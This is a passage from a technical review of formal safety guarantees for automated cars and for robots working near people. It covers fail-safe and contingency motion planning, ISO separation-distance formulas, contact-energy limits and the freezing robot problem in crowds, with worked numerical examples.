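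At a steady 25 metres per second, these numbers imply a gap of at least 5 + 25τ metres, where τ is the length of the hold in seconds. That is 7.5 metres for a hold of 0.1 seconds, 17.5 for half a second and 30 for a full second. Longer holds also led to larger gaps in the simulations. All three versions stopped safely when the front car braked at 4 m/s² to a standstill after 15 seconds of random acceleration.

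While driving, the controller can change how long it holds each input. With the largest possible safe sets, it can always switch from ten-step holds to five-step or one-step holds, because any input held for ten steps is also a permitted sequence of shorter holds. Before switching to a longer hold, it must check that the gap is large enough.

A gap of 7.5 metres at 90 km/h is safe only if the front car brakes no harder than the 4 m/s² assumed in the model. If it braked at 8 m/s², the controlled car would hit it within two seconds, at a closing speed of almost 8 metres per second, even with full braking from the next time step.

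### Fail-safe trajectories

On a motorway, other cars mostly move along their lanes, but in a town they also turn, merge and cross. A planner can compute a reachable set for each car, but these sets grow quickly. If a car's acceleration can be anywhere between −8 and 2 m/s², its possible positions span 5 metres after one second and 45 metres after three. Often no plan can avoid all these sets for its whole length.

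Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, solve this by verifying only as much of the plan as necessary. An ordinary planner first proposes a comfortable trajectory based on what the others will most likely do. The verification then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the reachable sets of all other road users, assuming that they obey the traffic rules.
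2. Find the last point on the proposed trajectory from which the car can still reach and maintain a safe state, such as standing still in a suitable place.
3. From that point, plan an emergency trajectory that avoids every reachable set and ends in such a safe state.
4. Drive the verified first part. If the next proposal also passes, replace the old emergency trajectory. Otherwise, carry it out.

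For example, a car drives at 20 m/s towards a junction 80 metres away, which another car might legally enter. Braking at 4 m/s², the first car needs 50 metres to stop, so it can continue for another 30 metres, or 1.5 seconds, before it must brake. If it replans 20 times a second, it can check about 30 times whether the way is clear. If the other car waits or has passed by then, the first car doesn't carry out its emergency plan to stop, and its passengers notice nothing.

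The proof has the same structure as the one for predictive safety filters. The car always has a verified fallback manoeuvre and replaces it only with another verified one. This works with any planner. *SanDRA* (2025), for instance, applies such checks to driving decisions made by a language model.

Fail-safe planning can also handle hidden traffic. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) discusses how hard a car should brake in an emergency manoeuvre and chooses 4 m/s² as a compromise. Suppose a car can see 50 metres ahead, takes half a second to react, and must be able to stop for a stationary obstacle just beyond its view. It can drive at up to 18 metres per second if its emergency braking is 4 m/s², but only 13 if it is a more comfortable 2 m/s². Planning for gentler emergency braking therefore makes the car drive more slowly all the time,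 even if it never has to carry out the manoeuvre.

*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) combines a probabilistic plan for normal driving with a fail-safe plan for the worst case. It also encloses the other car's possible positions at two consecutive steps in one rectangle to cover the time between samples, which many discrete-time proofs ignore.

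Pek and Althoff tested their method on a BMW 7-series, in some tests using random steering and acceleration commands as the intended motion. They also used recorded urban traffic to measure how often the method would intervene. They conclude that it could drastically reduce accidents without making the car overly cautious. They criticise RSS for assuming that other road users follow common-sense rules, since some may not, but their own guarantee depends on a similar assumption that others drive legally. Their method can adapt its predictions after detecting a violation, but it cannot anticipate the first one.

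### One plan with several endings

A fail-safe planner optimises for the most likely future and keeps an emergency exit. Contingency MPC optimises for several futures at once. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, review this work. The plan has a shared first stretch, the *trunk*, and a separate *branch* for each way events may turn out. The *branching time* t_b is when the car expects to know which branch applies. With two branches, the problem is

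minimise w₁ × (cost of plan 1) + w₂ × (cost of plan 2),

subject to plan 1 being safe if the other driver yields, plan 2 being safe if the driver does not, and both plans having the same inputs before t_b. The weights may come from estimated probabilities. They affect comfort and speed, but even a branch with a weight of 1% has to be safe. This is a small version of the disturbance trees used in min-max MPC, with a few meaningful events in place of every extreme disturbance.

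Suppose the junction is only 60 metres away. At a constant 20 metres per second, the car has half a second before it must brake at 4 m/s². If the other driver's intention is expected to become clear after one second, contingency MPC can choose a trunk that brakes at 2 m/s² from the start, which keeps a safe stop possible for 1.06 seconds. Under either plan, the car has slowed to 18 metres per second after one second, but the contingency plan uses half the braking force. In this example, contingency MPC makes the ride more comfortable but no safer or faster.

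If t_b = 0, there is no trunk, and the planner acts as if it already knew what will happen. If t_b lies beyond the horizon, a single input sequence has to suit every future, which makes the planner as cautious as it would be with open-loop prediction. *Parallel Branch Model Predictive Control on GPUs* (2025) assumes that the car fully knows the other driver's decision after the branching point. If the driver is still hesitating then, the car has to treat this as a refusal to yield and take the stopping branch. Some planners adapt t_b to the situation, for example by branching once the predicted futures are clearly distinguishable, or by calculating the latest time at which every branch is still safe.

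In 2013 Hardy and Campbell planned several paths with a shared first segment to avoid obstacles whose movements were uncertain. In 2019 Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes applied the same idea to the road surface, planning a left turn with one branch for normal grip and one for a slippery road. The shared segment must be drivable in both cases, so the car enters the turn at a speed it can still handle if the road is icy.

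Each branch can end in its own terminal set to extend safety beyond the horizon. For a car that wants to merge, Geurts and colleagues use two separate sets, one behind the other vehicle and one ahead of it. The guarantee covers only the events in the tree. Adding events makes the tree grow quickly, so *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) allows branching only in the first few steps.

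A shared first input is also useful when there is no uncertainty about events. In *Anytime Plug-and-Play Control with Contract-Based Distributed MPC* (2026), each car plans a safe trajectory and a fast one that ignores the other cars. The two trajectories must begin with the same input, so the car always applies an input from a safe plan, chosen where possible to suit fast driving.

Learned planners have also adopted this structure, but without the proof. *CoPlanner* (2025) uses a diffusion model, the type of network that many image generators use, to generate a short shared segment of the plan and several long continuations. According to Zheng and colleagues, it has no guarantee of recursive feasibility.

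### Physical hazards and unfamiliar scenes

Zheng and colleagues also compared the kinds of evidence researchers offer for each type of hazard. Researchers mostly give formal guarantees for hazards that involve distances, speeds and braking, but mostly use tests or statistical arguments for scenes unlike anything in the training data. Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "verification gap".

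A safety proof needs a set of states to avoid. The planner can calculate this set for a car that might pull out, using speed and acceleration limits. But when a police officer waves traffic onto the wrong side of the road, it is hard to recognise what the gesture means, and no equation describes that. Existing proofs for neural networks mostly cover small, well-defined changes to an image, whereas an unfamiliar scene can differ from the training data in any way and by any amount.

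MPC can still help by allowing more time for a decision. In a method by Sinha and colleagues, a fast test flags an unusual scene, and a branching MPC keeps every fallback manoeuvre possible while a slower large language model works out how to respond. The researchers tested the method on simulated driving and on landing quadrotors. There is no proof that the language model will choose the right response.

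Technical faults inside the car usually call for a different approach, because planning for several possible futures helps little once a component has failed. Most methods detect the fault and bring the car to a safe stop. One system does this after a power failure using only wheel-speed and steering-angle sensors. Detection is the weak point, because many methods assume that the car detects a fault at once, while real sensors often drift gradually.

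### Why the claim is about causing collisions

No controller can prevent a car from being hit while it waits at a red light. Researchers can therefore prove only that there will be no collision if other road users behave within the stated assumptions and the car's sensors, brakes and computer work as specified. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls this "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules.

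The theorem implies that if a collision occurs, at least one of its assumptions was false. Pek and Althoff see this as an advantage, because the manufacturer could then show that someone else broke the rules. That inference is valid only if the car's own sensors and brakes worked as assumed. If the collision happened because a camera failed to detect a motorcycle, the false assumption was about the car's own sensors, and the fault lies with the car.

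An automated car can be in many collisions without causing any. For example, one that often brakes hard for harmless shadows will be hit from behind more often than a human-driven car, though the following driver may be legally responsible each time. RSS partly addresses this with its fifth rule, which requires a car to avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another. Zheng and colleagues warn that even a fail-safe manoeuvre can provoke a collision if other road users do not behave as modelled. Comparisons between automated cars and human drivers therefore also need to include the total number of collisions, regardless of fault.

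### What companies and regulators rely on

In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye listed the kinds of safety evidence that the industry was promoting: miles driven, how often a safety driver had to take over, simulation, tests on a catalogue of scenarios, and companies' proprietary methods. They objected to counting miles mainly because so many would be needed. If human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours and automated cars should be a thousand times safer, a test would need about 30 billion miles. Any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Simulation avoids the driving, but someone has to show that the simulated drivers react realistically to each new version of the software. The arithmetic is sound, although Mobileye had an interest in these objections because it was proposing Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as the alternative.

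Existing standards cover parts of the problem. ISO 26262 deals with failures of a car's electronics and software, so a car can meet it and still make dangerous decisions. IEEE 2846 lists assumptions about other road users but leaves the behaviour of the automated car to the manufacturer.

Neither standard calls for robust MPC, and a company's interest in formal methods does not show that it uses robust MPC. Ford, for example, worked with the Technical University of Munich on *Formal Methods for Active Trajectory Verification*, but that was a research project. Mercedes-Benz equips its Drive Pilot system with redundant brakes and steering so that the car stays controllable if a component fails. This hardware would help the car carry out a fallback manoeuvre, whatever planning method was used.

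Even a car that uses MPC may have no robust guarantee. The highway planner in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2023) treats collision avoidance as a soft constraint, so it may produce a plan that comes too close to another car.

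## Robots acting near people

Drivers mostly keep to lanes and traffic rules, and a car's planner can rely on this, but a person in a workshop or a railway station can turn round within one step. Robots also come much closer to people than cars do, often within arm's reach, where the uncertainty set for the person soon covers all the space the robot could use. Engineers have therefore had to change what they try to prove.

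### Turning a person into a set

The simplest human reachable set needs only a maximum speed. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, compute such a set for each body part near a robot arm. They assume that a tracking system measures the person's pose with a bounded error and delay, and that no body part approaches the robot faster than 1.6 metres per second. Suppose the error is 2 centimetres and the delay 0.05 seconds. After another 0.4 seconds, a wrist can be anywhere within

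0.02 + 1.6 × (0.05 + 0.4) = 0.74 metres

of its measured position. The plan avoids contact if these sets never overlap with the space the arm might occupy.

The speed of 1.6 m/s is the walking speed in ISO 13855, a standard on how fast people approach machines. For a reaching hand or arm, the standard uses 2 m/s, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). A quick grab could therefore take a hand outside the set that Thumm and colleagues use, and someone running could leave a set based on either speed.

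Predicting what a person intends gives a much smaller set of possible positions than assuming only a top speed. Suppose someone is walking down a corridor at 1.2 m/s. If the planner assumes only a top speed of 1.6 m/s, the person could be anywhere in a disc of 32 square metres within two seconds. If it assumes a speed between 0.9 and 1.5 m/s and a heading within 20 degrees of the present one, the set covers only 2 square metres. But if the person stops to answer the phone, they immediately leave the predicted set.

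*LEAP-CBF* (2026) shows the effect of a wrong prediction in a hardware test that used a small drone in place of a person. A four-legged robot had to visit four waypoints while avoiding the drone. The safety filters were trained on a model in which the drone keeps its heading and speed, but in the test the drone randomly turned towards the robot. In one encounter, a Hamilton–Jacobi filter failed to prevent a collision. The paper's own filter, designed to handle departures from the model, avoided the collision and had the best safety rate overall.

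### Why contact cannot be ruled out

A person walking at 1.6 m/s can catch a robot that drives at 1 m/s. If their centres start 6 metres apart and each has a radius of 0.3 metres, the chase takes at most 9 seconds. A faster robot can escape only until it reaches a wall or another person, and an arm bolted to a table cannot escape at all. If the safety requirement were "no contact, whatever the person does", the robot would usually have no safe state to start from.

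Researchers therefore prove that the robot will have stopped before any contact, or will be moving too gently to injure anyone. The states in which the robot is stationary then serve as the terminal set. Thumm and colleagues use the same proof as for fail-safe driving, with braking along the planned path as the arm's fallback manoeuvre.

The two versions of the claim correspond to two methods in the robot safety standards. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) explains that *speed and separation monitoring* does not allow contact, so the robot must stop before the person can reach it. *Power and force limiting* allows contact but limits the robot's speed based on its mass, its shape and the body part it might touch.

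### The distance needed to stop

The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, gives the minimum distance for speed and separation monitoring as a sum of six terms. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, list them as

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Suppose a person approaches a robot arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 1 m/s. The arm needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake at a steady rate.

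| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | distance the person covers before the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| S_r | distance the robot covers while reacting | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | distance the robot covers while braking | ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| C | how far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | depends on the sensor |
| Z_d | error in the person's measured position | depends on the sensor |
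| Z_r | error in the robot's measured position | typically 0.1 mm |

The first three terms add up to 0.89 metres. The formula in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, which is also the source of the typical value for Z_r, groups them by time and gives the same result: 2.6 × 0.1 + 2.1 × 0.3 = 0.89. (Himmelsbach and colleagues print the constant version of S_h without brackets, as 1.6·T_r + T_s, which would add metres to seconds. The integral they print just before it leads to the version in the table.)

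The separation distance also includes sensing margins. For a light curtain that detects objects at least d millimetres wide, ISO 13855 sets the intrusion distance C to 8(d − 14) millimetres. With d = 30, this adds 0.13 metres and brings the total to 1.02 metres.

The person's movement, S_h, accounts for almost three quarters of the 0.89 metres. Stronger brakes help mainly because they give the person less time to approach. If the arm could brake in 0.15 seconds, the distance would fall to about 0.58 metres, and 0.24 of the 0.32 metres saved would come from S_h.

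A slower robot also stops sooner. With the same reaction time and deceleration, the distance before sensing margins is 0.16 + 0.58v + 0.15v² metres for an arm speed of v:

| Arm speed (m/s) | Distance needed (m) |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.92 |

The robot cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) use a simpler rule. A laser scanner monitors an inner and an outer field around the robot. The robot stops if anyone enters the inner field and runs at its normal speed if the outer field is empty. If someone is only in the outer field, the robot's speed depends linearly on their distance. In the paper's example, the speed rises from zero at 0.16 metres to 1 m/s at 0.89 metres. This is safe because the required distance grows faster at higher speeds, so between those two points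 it stays below the distance set by the linear rule. At 0.5 m/s, the person is 0.53 metres away, slightly more than the required 0.49.

### The cost of always expecting someone to approach

Such an arm gets very little done near a busy person. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, tested an industrial version of the method with a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.25 metres. The method always assumes that the person is approaching at 1.6 m/s. Its formula limits the arm to 0.56 m/s when the person is a metre away and requires it to stand still when the person is within half a metre. In a simulation of about four hours with recorded human motion, the arm's average speed setting was 15% of normal, and it completed 41 rounds of a pick-and-place task.

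The alternative method measures the person's speed and acceleration and assumes that the acceleration stays constant while the arm brakes. A barrier function then keeps the smallest predicted distance above the 0.25-metre margin. One version of the controller completed 994 rounds, but it swerved far from the planned path, which could make it hit a wall or confuse the person. A second version is allowed to slow down along the path but must stay within a tube around it. It reduced the average path error by 63% in simulation and by about half on a real arm. If the optimisation has no solution, the arm brakes as hard as its motors allow.

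Parma and colleagues gain the extra speed by making a weaker assumption about safety, relying on the 0.25-metre margin to absorb unpredicted changes in acceleration. The arm takes 0.55 seconds to react and stop from 1 m/s. A person who unexpectedly accelerates towards it at 2 m/s² covers an extra 0.30 metres in that time, which is more than the margin. In the worst case, the arm would touch the person just before coming to rest.

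A robot can also gain speed by using different sets for different kinds of object. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose shorter distances for driverless vehicles than for people, and use thermal cameras to tell the two apart at up to 4 metres. The camera may fail to recognise a person in thick clothing, and the robot would then apply the shorter distance to them.

### What the standards cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) incorporated most of ISO/TS 15066 into a new edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for installing industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new texts. The distance formulas are now in a binding annex. The force and pressure limits for 29 body regions are in an annex that is only informative, although the main text requires installers to measure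 forces and pressures where contact is possible.

The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot", because only a complete application can be safe for collaboration. For example, the same arm may be harmless with a rubber gripper and dangerous with a knife.

The ISO standard applies only to workplaces where the public has no access and the operators are working adults. It excludes service robots that the public can approach, medical uses and the hazards of moving robots around on mobile platforms. An engineer can therefore use it to calculate a distance for a welding arm, but it does not cover a delivery robot in a shopping centre.

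Humanoids are hard to stop safely, even in a factory. An arm can lock its joints, but a humanoid that suddenly stops its legs may fall over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* reports that the stopping time depends on the balance controller and on where the robot is in its stride. The robot may also be walking towards the person when the alarm goes off. The paper bases the distance between robot and person on the longest stopping time measured, and restricts where and how fast the humanoid may walk. It explicitly does not claim that this distance is certified.

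### Limiting the energy of a contact

Thumm and colleagues let a robot arm keep moving when contact is possible, as long as its kinetic energy stays below an injury limit. The limit depends on the body part, the shape of the tool and whether the person can recoil. For a sharp edge hitting a hand, it is 0.02 joules if the hand is pressed against a table and 0.375 joules if the hand can move away freely. At the effective mass of 4.3 kilograms in one of their tests, these limits correspond to speeds of 0.10 and 0.42 m/s.

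One controller uses reachable sets to check whether the robot could clamp a person's body part. It rules this out if, for example, the gap between the arm and the table is wider than the body part, or if every point on the arm's link is moving away from the table.

This is more careful than the common rule that an arm is safe below 0.25 m/s. At that speed, the same arm carries 0.13 joules of kinetic energy, which exceeds the limits for the face (0.11 joules) and for a hand clamped against an edge.

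To compare methods, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes each. They then simulated how much of its own work a robot arm with a blunt tool would have done under each method.

| Method | Share of unrestricted motion completed | Proven safe under the study's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | yes |
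| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | no |
| Stop at the last safe moment | 59.2% | yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | no |
| Limit energy, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | yes |
| Limit energy, distinguishing free contact from clamping | 92.6% | yes |

The arm stood still during the recordings, so the people had no reason to react to it. Results were similar with a real moving arm, at 93.7% for the full method and 55.9% for stopping at the last safe moment. The more detailed analysis therefore made the arm faster here, and the proof still held.

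Thumm and colleagues tested the injury limits by pressing four tool shapes against a force sensor that imitated five parts of the body. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. They entered the person's position by hand, so the results confirm the energy calculation but not the tracking. The proof also covers only the first impact. The arm relies on a force sensor and a reaction within 0.1 seconds to limit lasting pressure.

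The proof also assumes that people do not actively move into a painful contact. When the controller checks whether contact is possible, it assumes a hand can approach at 1.6 m/s, but when it calculates the impact, it assumes the hand and robot close in on each other no faster than the robot is moving. No robot can avoid the need for this assumption, because a person can exceed the contact limit by hitting a stationary robot arm. A human forearm with an effective mass of 2.6 kilograms moving at 1.6 m/s has 3.3 joules of kinetic energy, more than twice the 1.3-joule limit for a blunt contact.

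A planner must also predict where the robot's own arm will be. According to Lunardi and colleagues, Michaux and colleagues (2025) compute reachable sets for an arm with uncertain dynamics and combine them with a robust tracking controller. These sets cover the arm's motion but not the person's. *Reachability-based Trajectory Design with Neural Implicit Safety Constraints* (2023) presents a related planner that assumes all obstacles stand still, and suggests treating hidden parts of the scene as obstacles. Near people, the planner would need obstacles that grow with time, like the sets around the wrist.

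### Walking and driving robots

Researchers have mostly tested mobile robots with balls and boxes as obstacles. In *Layered Safety*, Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026) rolled balls at a four-legged robot and a humanoid, both using only onboard laser sensors. A predictive filter planned safe velocities over a short horizon, and a faster barrier-function filter corrected each command. The table shows how often the robots avoided all the balls.

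| Test | Predictive filter only | Fast filter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ball at 1.0 m/s | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| One ball at 1.5 m/s | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Two balls at 1.0 m/s | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| Three balls at 1.5 m/s | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| Humanoid, one ball at 1.1 m/s | 60% | 100% | 100% |

An MPC controller with ordinary state constraints failed all ten trials with one slow ball. The combined filters clearly outperform either filter alone, but their failures matter because 1.5 m/s is slightly below the walking speed in the standards. If the other results also come from ten trials each, even a score of 100% is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

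Yamaguchi and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe if it follows its velocity commands accurately enough. The model used to compute those commands does not limit the robot's speed, so the proof does not cover a ball that arrives faster than the robot can get out of the way. The planner extrapolates the scene from two recent maps, which works better for a rolling ball than for a person who changes direction. The robots also avoided a dog and several people, but only in demonstrations.

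*Shield-Loco* aims to keep a four-legged robot from stepping on objects such as phones, packages and cables. Its filter replans three times a second and plans five footsteps ahead. In simulation, the robot still touched obstacles in about 30 time steps on average, although the filter was given the exact shape and position of each one. Collisions only add a penalty to the filter's objective, so it can greatly reduce them but can't guarantee that none occur.

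In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) trains neural networks to supply MPC with a terminal set for obstacles that the robot has just detected, including moving ones. The network outputs a correction, which can never be negative, and the controller subtracts it from the distance to the obstacle. A state counts as safe if the result is positive. The network therefore can never mark the inside of a detected obstacle as safe, however wrong its output is. It can still mark a state as safe when the robot has too little room to stop. For example, if a robot that can only brake is 0.8 metres from a wall and needs 1 metre to stop, the correction should be 1. If the network outputs 0.7 instead, the result is +0.1 and the state counts as safe. In simulations and hardware tests with ground and flying robots, the method avoided collisions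 better than controllers that considered distance alone, especially with short horizons and moving obstacles.

### The freezing robot problem

In a crowd, avoiding every position that each person might reach can leave a robot with no path at all. Trautman and Krause described this in 2010 as the freezing robot problem. Suppose two people stand 4 metres apart and a robot wants to drive between them. If the robot and both people have a radius of 0.3 metres, the robot's centre must stay at least 0.6 metres from each person's centre. Walking towards each other at 1.6 m/s, the people could make the gap too narrow for the robot within 0.9 seconds. A robot that starts 3 metres away and moves at 1 m/s cannot get through in time, so the planner rejects the gap, even if neither person is likely to move.

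Better prediction of each person's path does not always help. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports the argument that a robot can freeze even if it knows everyone's future path exactly. If a row of people walks towards the robot, each a metre from the next, and the robot needs 1.2 metres between their centres, it has no gap to pass through. A human in the robot's place would keep walking, and two people in the row would each move 10 centimetres aside to make room.

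A weaker guarantee, that the robot stops before contact, is much easier to meet. With the numbers used for the arm, a robot half a metre from the nearest person may still drive at about 0.5 m/s, because it can stop in time. But if sensing errors add 0.25 metres to the required distance, the robot has to stand still whenever someone is within 0.41 metres, as happens in a full station hall.

One way to keep a robot from freezing among pedestrians is to steer it around areas where they would hem it in, which works only if there is another route. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where these areas will form and routes the robot around them. The paper reports up to 50% higher success rates and over 80% less freezing than earlier methods in difficult scenarios.

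### Counting on people to make room

The other reply is that people make room for the robot, so the planner should expect them to. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes an early method of this kind, Interactive Gaussian Processes, which assumes that people and robot cooperate to find paths. The method should work for people who are already moving. Other researchers had the robot ask permission to pass between people standing in conversation.

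*SICNav* (Samavi, Han and colleagues, 2023) builds cooperation into MPC. It models each person as following optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, a rule under which two walkers each make half of the change needed to avoid the other. Each person's predicted movement is therefore the solution of a small optimisation that depends on the robot's plan. The planner replaces each optimisation with the equations that its solution must satisfy, and solves for the robot's and the people's motion together. This means it can find plans in which the robot moves forward, relying on people to step aside.

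Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues (2025) later ran the system in the field for nearly 7 kilometres over two hours, in indoor and outdoor places that were new to it (*Deploying SICNav in the Field*). The robot averaged just under 1 m/s, so it evidently did not spend much time frozen. Two hours is too short to show how often people fail to cooperate. Even two hours without a collision would be compatible with a rate of up to 1.5 collisions per hour.

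SICNav enforces its safety constraints assuming that people follow the avoidance rule in its model, so its guarantee covers only people who do. The earlier guarantees cover every movement up to a maximum speed. Suppose a robot and a pedestrian approach each other head-on and need 0.6 metres between their centres. The robot moves 0.3 metres to one side and expects the pedestrian to do the same. If the pedestrian is looking at a phone and walks straight on, they collide unless the robot notices in time. A child or a blind person may not follow the rule either, and a model that is right about most people gives no bound for those who don't.

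A designer can use the cooperative model to choose a path and still check at every step that the robot can stop before anyone could reach it. If the pedestrian with the phone does not move aside, the robot stops, so the guarantee does not depend on the avoidance rule. But in a dense crowd, this check makes the robot freeze again. To keep moving there, the robot would have to be light and slow enough that contact does no harm. Even at 0.25 m/s, a 50-kilogram delivery robot has 1.6 joules of kinetic energy, which is the limit Thumm and colleagues use for blunt contact with the chest.
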